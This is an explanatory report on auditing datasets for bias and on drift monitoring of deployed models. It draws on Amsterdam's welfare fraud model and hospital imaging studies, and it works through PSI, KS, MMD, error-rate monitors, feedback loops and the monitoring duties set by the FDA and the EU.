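In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of the model on nearly 1,600 applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors.

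The model probably raised too many flags because it had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the gap between men and women would be 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the gap would be 4.4 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

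Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

The early audits were still worthwhile because they kept the city from using the first version on real applicants. But good results on past applications did not show that the corrected model would be fair to new ones. A small live trial was a better test, and it worked as a safeguard because the city measured the results by group and was willing to stop. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry has not been fully updated. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers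 do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### When the labels are biased

Balanced data can still have biased labels, which a sampling audit can miss. Asudeh and colleagues' coverage method, for instance, does not consider labels. An audit of errors can also miss this bias if it uses the same labels the model was trained on.

Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 100 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers identify all 200 but also wrongly label 50 blameless people in the second group. If a model reproduces these labels perfectly, an audit that uses them will measure an error rate of zero for both groups, even though the model wrongly flags the same 50 people. To detect this, the auditor would need staff to re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the original decision or the applicant's group.

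The label may also measure the wrong thing, as when a hospital uses cost in place of medical need.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Auditors can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them, and privacy law may keep auditors from seeing records that do exist. European data protection law kept Lighthouse Reports from getting individual applicants' records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals for eight characteristics, such as gender and Dutch citizenship. This let outsiders check much of the city's work, but they had to trust its figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

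Separate totals for gender and nationality also cannot show how a model treats migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave bias against such subgroups.

Auditors sometimes guess people's groups from names or photographs, but wrong guesses make differences between the groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 20% and 5%, and the auditor puts 20% of each group in the other. The measured rates will be 17% and 8%, so the gap will appear to be 9 points instead of 15.

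Collecting better information can itself do harm. Raji and colleagues give the example of IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, which used photographs from Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset.

### When the outside standard misses people too

The outside standard that an audit compares a dataset against can have the same gaps as the dataset. Suppose a group is 10% of a city's population, but the census counts only 80% of the group while counting everyone else. The group then appears to be 8.2% of the population, and a dataset with that share would pass the audit even though it under-represents the group.

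People who appear in no records are the hardest to account for. Auditors can sometimes estimate their number by comparing two lists. Suppose police know of 200 assault victims in a city, a hospital knows of 150, and 50 people are on both lists. The police list then includes a third of the hospital's patients. If it also includes a third of all victims, there are 600 in total:

200 × 150 / 50 = 600

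The two lists contain 300 different people, so another 300 would be missing from both. But this calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Migrants who fear deportation may avoid both the police and the hospital, in which case the true number of victims would be higher than 600. An auditor might reach some of them through a survey run by an organisation they trust, though the people most afraid of being recorded would probably be the least willing to take part.

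## What drift monitors detect and when they stay silent

An audit describes a dataset or a model at one point in time. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model did well on past applications and then made new mistakes in its live pilot, so someone has to keep checking a model after it goes into use. Drift monitors automate part of this work by comparing incoming data or model errors with a baseline and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a set amount. Most look only at the data going into a model, because it is available immediately. Others track the error rate, which requires true outcomes, or try to estimate accuracy without them.

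### Comparing one feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure in credit scoring and much of industry. An analyst sorts a feature into categories and compares the share of records in each category with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of a lender's past applicants rented their homes, and 60% of this month's applicants do:

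(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means large change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these bands to a proposal by Lewis. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. The lender's index would not reach 0.1 until about 66% of applicants rented.

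Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the customary bands have no statistical basis, because they ignore the number of records and categories. Ba builds on an earlier result that provides a proper test. With n old records, m new ones and r categories, the quantity [nm / (n + m)] × PSI follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For the lender's two categories and samples of equal size, the test gives these thresholds:

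| Records in each sample | Smallest index significant at the 5% level | Share of renters that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.154 | 69% |
| 190 | 0.040 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 51.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000008 | 50.1% |

The 0.1 rule therefore raises too many false alarms in small samples and would miss many real changes in large ones. It works worst when there are many categories and few records. With ten categories and 100 records in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about five times in six.

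Rare categories can also cause false alarms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small category can dominate the index. A category that shrinks from 2% of records to 0.1% adds 0.057, more than the whole change in renters. If a category is empty in one of the samples, the index is infinite. Ba recommends the related Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small because it stays finite, though it is also less sensitive to change.

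The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a numerical feature, such as income, between two samples without sorting it into categories. For every income, it finds the share of people in each sample who earn that much or less, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the gap is largest at $20,000, with 30% of past applicants and 42% of new ones earning that much or less. At the 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm if the gap is larger than about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm), where n and m are the sample sizes. This gap of 0.12 would raise no alarm with 200 people in each sample, where the threshold is 0.136, but it would raise one with 500 in each, where the threshold is 0.086.

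In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, researchers combined a KS test with a classifier trained to recognise drift in X-rays. The test found no significant change in images like the original ones (p = 0.41) but flagged images from another manufacturer's machines (p < 0.001).

### Comparing whole records

Checking each feature separately can miss a change in the relationship between features. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are women, half are over 60, and men and women used to be equally likely to be over 60. If all the women are now over 60 and all the men are younger, the distributions of sex and age haven't changed, so neither the PSI nor the KS test would detect the shift.

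Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete records. It needs a measure of similarity, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If records have an average similarity of 0.62 within the old sample, 0.60 within the new one and 0.55 across the two, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To test whether 0.12 is large, the software pools the records, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², repeating the split and calculation perhaps 999 times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 0.12 or higher.

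Images have too many pixels for these tests to work well on them directly, so developers usually compress each image into a shorter list of numbers first. They can also run the tests on the model's predictions, which it already produces.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared drift-detection methods on two standard collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images or removed some images of one class, then measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predicted probability of each class. It detected 47% of changes with samples of 100 images and 79% with samples of 10,000. For large changes, the rates were 82% and 100%.

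Removing images of one class was among the hardest changes to detect. The best method detected it only 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. A monitor may well miss that a group has begun to disappear from the data.

### Why monitors raise false alarms

Suppose a bank tests 100 independent features for drift every day at the 5% level. Even if none of them changes, the chance of a day without an alarm is 0.6%. The bank should expect five false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

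The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.05% level, which lowers the chance of any false alarm on a given day to about 5%, or false alarms on roughly 18 days a year. The tests also become less sensitive, so the lender would need about 600 applicants in each sample, instead of 190, for an index of 0.04 to count as significant.

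Ba recommends a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.0010, the third with 0.0015 and so on. It flags every feature up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, it would flag four features, while Bonferroni would flag two. On average, at most 5% of the features it flags will be false alarms.

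Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent alarms about changes that are real but harmless. Under the thresholds above, a lender with a million records could get an alarm because the share of renters rose from 50% to 50.2%. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift even between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right, which makes no practical difference to a classifier.

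A drift monitor can raise an alarm when a model has lost no accuracy. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal numbers that two classifiers computed from each chest X-ray, but only in directions that the final layer ignores. The predictions stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor on a compressed version of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor on the classifiers' outputs raised none.

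The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. But using the size of the internal change to estimate how much the predicted probabilities would worsen was no more accurate than guessing the average.

When Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of two other classifiers, the internal monitor detected none of the six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones. This doesn't show that output monitors are always better, because the two monitors measure different things and neither directly measures harm.

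A team rarely has past drops in performance on which to base its alarm threshold. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the baseline period is by definition stable, so it contains no examples of drift. The researchers set a threshold in advance on a combined drift score and checked it against performance. When the score exceeded the threshold, the model's AUC was much less likely to stay within its normal range.

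### What happened when COVID-19 reached a hospital

Most experiments on drift use artificial changes, but *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real one, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model checked each image for 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, patients with other illnesses began to stay away.

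Radiologists could see the difference, but the model's average AUC hardly changed. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the change after a delay, and also detected the end of the first wave. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. They are right, but a hospital might reasonably have left the model alone if it was still as accurate as before. The stronger reason to detect the drift is that the model had no category for COVID-19, so its AUC on the 14 old conditions could not show how it handled the new one.

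The averages also hid some changes. When the researchers varied the mix of patients from different hospital sites, aggregate scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions moved more.

Detecting drift could also be slow because the test needed many images. In a simulation that added more and more male patients, a test on 500 images never came close to significance. With 4,000 images, it became significant only when men made up an additional 40% of the sample. The study's three sites together produced about 4,000 usable images a month, so a smaller hospital might need many months to collect enough for one reliable comparison.

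### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

All of these tests have a limit that more data or better statistics cannot remove. A lender's applicants in two cities might have identical incomes, debts and jobs, even though rising rents in one city have doubled the default rate at every income level. A monitor that receives only the applications gets the same data from both cities, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither, and it will be wrong in one of them.

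Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help with concept drift like this, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. An input monitor can detect it only when the inputs happen to change at the same time.

### Tracking the error rate

With true outcomes, a monitor can look for errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) calculates the model's error rate, p, over all n cases so far, along with its standard error:

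s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning if p + s later rises to the stored p plus two of the stored standard errors, and raises an alarm if p + s reaches the stored p plus three.

Suppose a model gets 100 of its first 1,000 cases wrong, and that this is its best performance so far. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the alarm is set at about 12.8%. If the error rate then doubles to 20%, the alarm comes after about 240 more cases. If the model had already handled 10,000 cases with 10% errors, the alarm would take about 640 more cases, because the new errors would be averaged with many more earlier results.

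ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent cases and repeatedly tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their error rates differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window then holds mostly cases from after the change, so the measured error rate moves towards 20% instead of staying at a blend of 10% and 20%. While the error rate is stable, the window grows, which lets ADWIN detect smaller differences. It also detects improvements, which DDM isn't designed to do.

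Both methods have to wait for outcomes. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a month and waits a year to record whether each borrower defaulted. If the default rate rises from 10% to 20%, the lender will make 6,000 loans before it has complete outcomes for the first month affected, and about 600 more of them will default than at the old rate. Early defaults would give some warning, but the lender would need to know how many to expect by each month.

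An organisation can pay experts to label a sample sooner. Kore and colleagues suggest using an input alarm to decide when this is worth the money. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the new records that look least like the old ones. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the records this way gave a good idea of the model's accuracy.

A monitoring sample has to match the current population. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. If a model makes errors on 5% of men and 20% of women, the monthly check will show an error rate of 6.5%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate will rise to 18.5%, but the check will still show 6.5%.

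Automatic labels can also drift. Software produced the labels in the Mississauga data from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians write more negatively about obese patients. If a hospital began to see more obese patients, the labelling software might make more mistakes. The model's measured accuracy could then stay the same while its true accuracy fell.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

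Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer in 800 cases and 60% sure in 200. If those probabilities are right, its expected accuracy is:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

If next month's cases split evenly between the two levels, the estimate falls to 77.5%, and the team knows to investigate before any outcomes arrive. More elaborate versions train a second model to predict where the first will make errors.

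These estimates work only if the model is still right as often at each confidence level as it was before. After the rise in defaults, the lender's model might be right in only 80% of the cases where its confidence is 95%, but the estimate would not change. Badea and colleagues also note the opposite failure, in which confidence changes but the errors do not.

In Badea and colleagues' experiments, the usefulness of an estimate depended on the measure of harm. The change in the model's average predicted probabilities was a good guide to how much its Brier score would worsen, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average change. But when they used the same signal to predict the loss of AUC, the error was 63% larger than with the simple guess. They also trained models to predict errors on individual images, but these models explained no more than 8% of the variation.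 They acknowledge that better error predictors might do much more.

### Monitoring each group separately

If a 10% error rate doubles for a group that makes up 5% of cases, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A monitor of the overall rate would need 14,400 cases for that rise to be twice its standard error. A monitor that tracks the group separately would need 36 people from the group, who would arrive among about 720 cases. The separate monitor is therefore 20 times as fast, but monitoring more groups increases the chance of a false alarm.

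Input monitors can also be less sensitive to some groups than to others. Kore and colleagues' combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. Rarity may have contributed, since the younger patients were only 6% of all patients, but the pattern did not hold for inpatients and outpatients. The hospitals did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody could test whether the monitor was less sensitive to some racial groups.

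In a study of surgical patients, Davis and colleagues found that a pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. This suggests that monitoring each group separately is worth the extra alarms. The hospitals had records of patients' outcomes and race, but many organisations have neither.

### Monitoring language models

A chatbot operator could sort requests into fixed categories, such as billing questions and complaints, and apply the stability index to them. Ba's test suits this kind of data. It would show whether people had started asking about different things, but not whether the answers had become worse.

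To monitor a model's answers, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alarm based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible values. The alarm sounds if entropy rises by more than 0.001 units per step, or 0.0005 for safety-critical uses. These limits are adjustable, and a team would need evidence about its own system before relying on them. An alarm based on entropy alone could also miss a complete reversal, because a model that answers 90% of a given kind of request and refuses 10% has the same entropy as one that answers 10% and refuses 90%.

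### Why a feedback loop raises no alarm

In the hypothetical city, half of the crime is in district B, but police send 80% of patrols to district A and only 20% to B. Recorded incidents follow the patrols, so 80% of this year's records come from A, as they did last year, and the stability index is exactly zero. The model forecast that 80% of recorded incidents would be in A, and 80% were, so a monitor of its errors also detects no problem. A performance estimate based on the model's confidence would look excellent too.

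The monitors are working as designed. They compare new data with the baseline, and here the same patrols produced both. Error-rate monitors usually catch what input monitors miss because outcomes provide independent evidence, but here the outcomes depend on where the model sent the police.

The monitor could even raise an alarm when the data improve. If the police divided their patrols equally, half of the new incidents would come from each district, and the index would be:

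(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.42

That is far above 0.25, the usual threshold for action. The forecast would also look badly wrong. A manager who trusted the alarm might go back to the old patrols, and the index would then return to zero.

A monitor can also miss a loop that is still growing if the baseline moves with the loop. Suppose A's share of incidents rises from 60% to 80% by one percentage point a month. A monitor that compares each month with the one before would start with an index of about 0.0004 and never come near 0.1. Comparing the final month with the original 60% would give an index of 0.20. A moving baseline suits sudden changes much better than slow ones. Kore and colleagues used one for the pandemic, which is why their test could detect the end of the first wave as well as its start.

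Monitors can break the silence only with data that do not depend on the model's decisions, or a record of how they depend on them:

- **Patrol hours.** Officers discover crimes at the same rate per patrol hour in both districts, so a monitor of that rate would show no sign that A is worse. With only 10 crimes in B, though, the true rate there could be anywhere from about half to almost twice the measured one.
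- **A survey of victims.** If the survey found 50 crimes, 25 in each district, that would be enough to reject a forecast of 80% in A. It would not help with drug crime.
- **The source of each incident.** Separating victims' reports from officers' discoveries would show whether the two disagree about where crime is. Reporting rates can differ between districts, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate and not proof of a loop.
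- **Random patrols.** Sending a few patrols to places chosen by chance is a form of exploration, and crimes discovered on them do not depend on the forecast.

Similar problems affect other systems. A lender's monitor has no repayment data for applicants who were refused loans. When a hospital's model predicts sepsis and doctors prevent it, an error monitor counts the prediction as a mistake, so it may raise an alarm because the model is helping.

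### What regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers monitor their AI products after sale. It suggests that a monitoring plan describe how the company will detect changes in performance, look for their causes and correct problems. Possible causes include new patient demographics, shifts in the inputs, corrupted data and changes in users' behaviour. According to the draft, users may not notice a decline if the process is highly automated, or if the software makes a prognosis and other clinicians see the patient later.

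Most of this is advice. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for products allowed on the market because they resemble existing ones. It can require one for new types of device and for those that need full approval.

The draft dates from January 2025. It was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency has also been looking for better methods. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions, and asks what should trigger a closer evaluation. In August 2026, it again asked for views on monitoring after sale in a discussion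 paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

In the European Union, monitoring will be a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The duties begin three months later for stand-alone systems, so their providers may have as little as three months to build their monitoring if they wait for the template.

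Neither Article 72 nor the FDA's draft section on monitoring specifies a test or an alarm threshold. That seems sensible, because the right threshold depends so much on the sample and the use. But it also lets a company comply by planning to monitor only the stability index.

The EU duty exempts the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement agencies that use a system. That might well include patrol logs and records of how officers acted on a score, which a provider would need to discover a feedback loop. Systems that forecast crime by place are outside the high-risk rules, so the exemption matters mainly for tools that assess individuals.

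### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that something differs from the baseline, and the right response depends on the cause. Data faults are worth checking first because they are common and easy to fix. Each category's contribution to the stability index can show which category changed most. Staff can then label a sample of recent cases to see whether accuracy has fallen, and for whom.

| What the team finds | Sensible response |
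|---|---|
| A fault in the data, such as temperatures arriving in a different unit | Correct the data and leave the model alone |
| Different inputs but the same accuracy for every group | Keep the model, and record why |
| A change in the overall rate of an outcome, as in flu season | Adjust the predicted probabilities |
| A lasting change in what the inputs imply | Retrain on new cases, then test again by group |
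| A drop in accuracy straight after a model update | Roll back to the previous version |
| Serious errors and no version that avoids them | Withdraw the model |
| Outcomes that depend on the model's own decisions | Collect outside data before retraining |

Rolling back to an earlier version is quick, but it helps only if the new version caused the problem. When the Boston hospital changed its diagnosis codes, an older model that relied on the old codes would have failed too. Withdrawing a model requires another way to do the work. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, but a hospital that had relied on a model for years might have fewer staff able to work without it.

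Badea and colleagues recommend matching the response to the kind of alarm. A change in a model's internal numbers could justify checking the scanner or the image processing. Human review, recalibration or a rollback requires evidence that the predictions have become worse.

The FDA now lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. The company can then make those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The final guidance came out on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). This should shorten the time between a drift alarm and a repair, but only for changes the manufacturer foresaw.

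Teams often reset the monitor's baseline after retraining so that it stops raising alarms about a change they have already dealt with. If they keep only the new baseline, they can't detect slow drift. If police in the hypothetical city retrained and reset the baseline every month, they would never see A's share climb from 60% to 80%. They could keep the original baseline too, and compare both with the latest victim survey.
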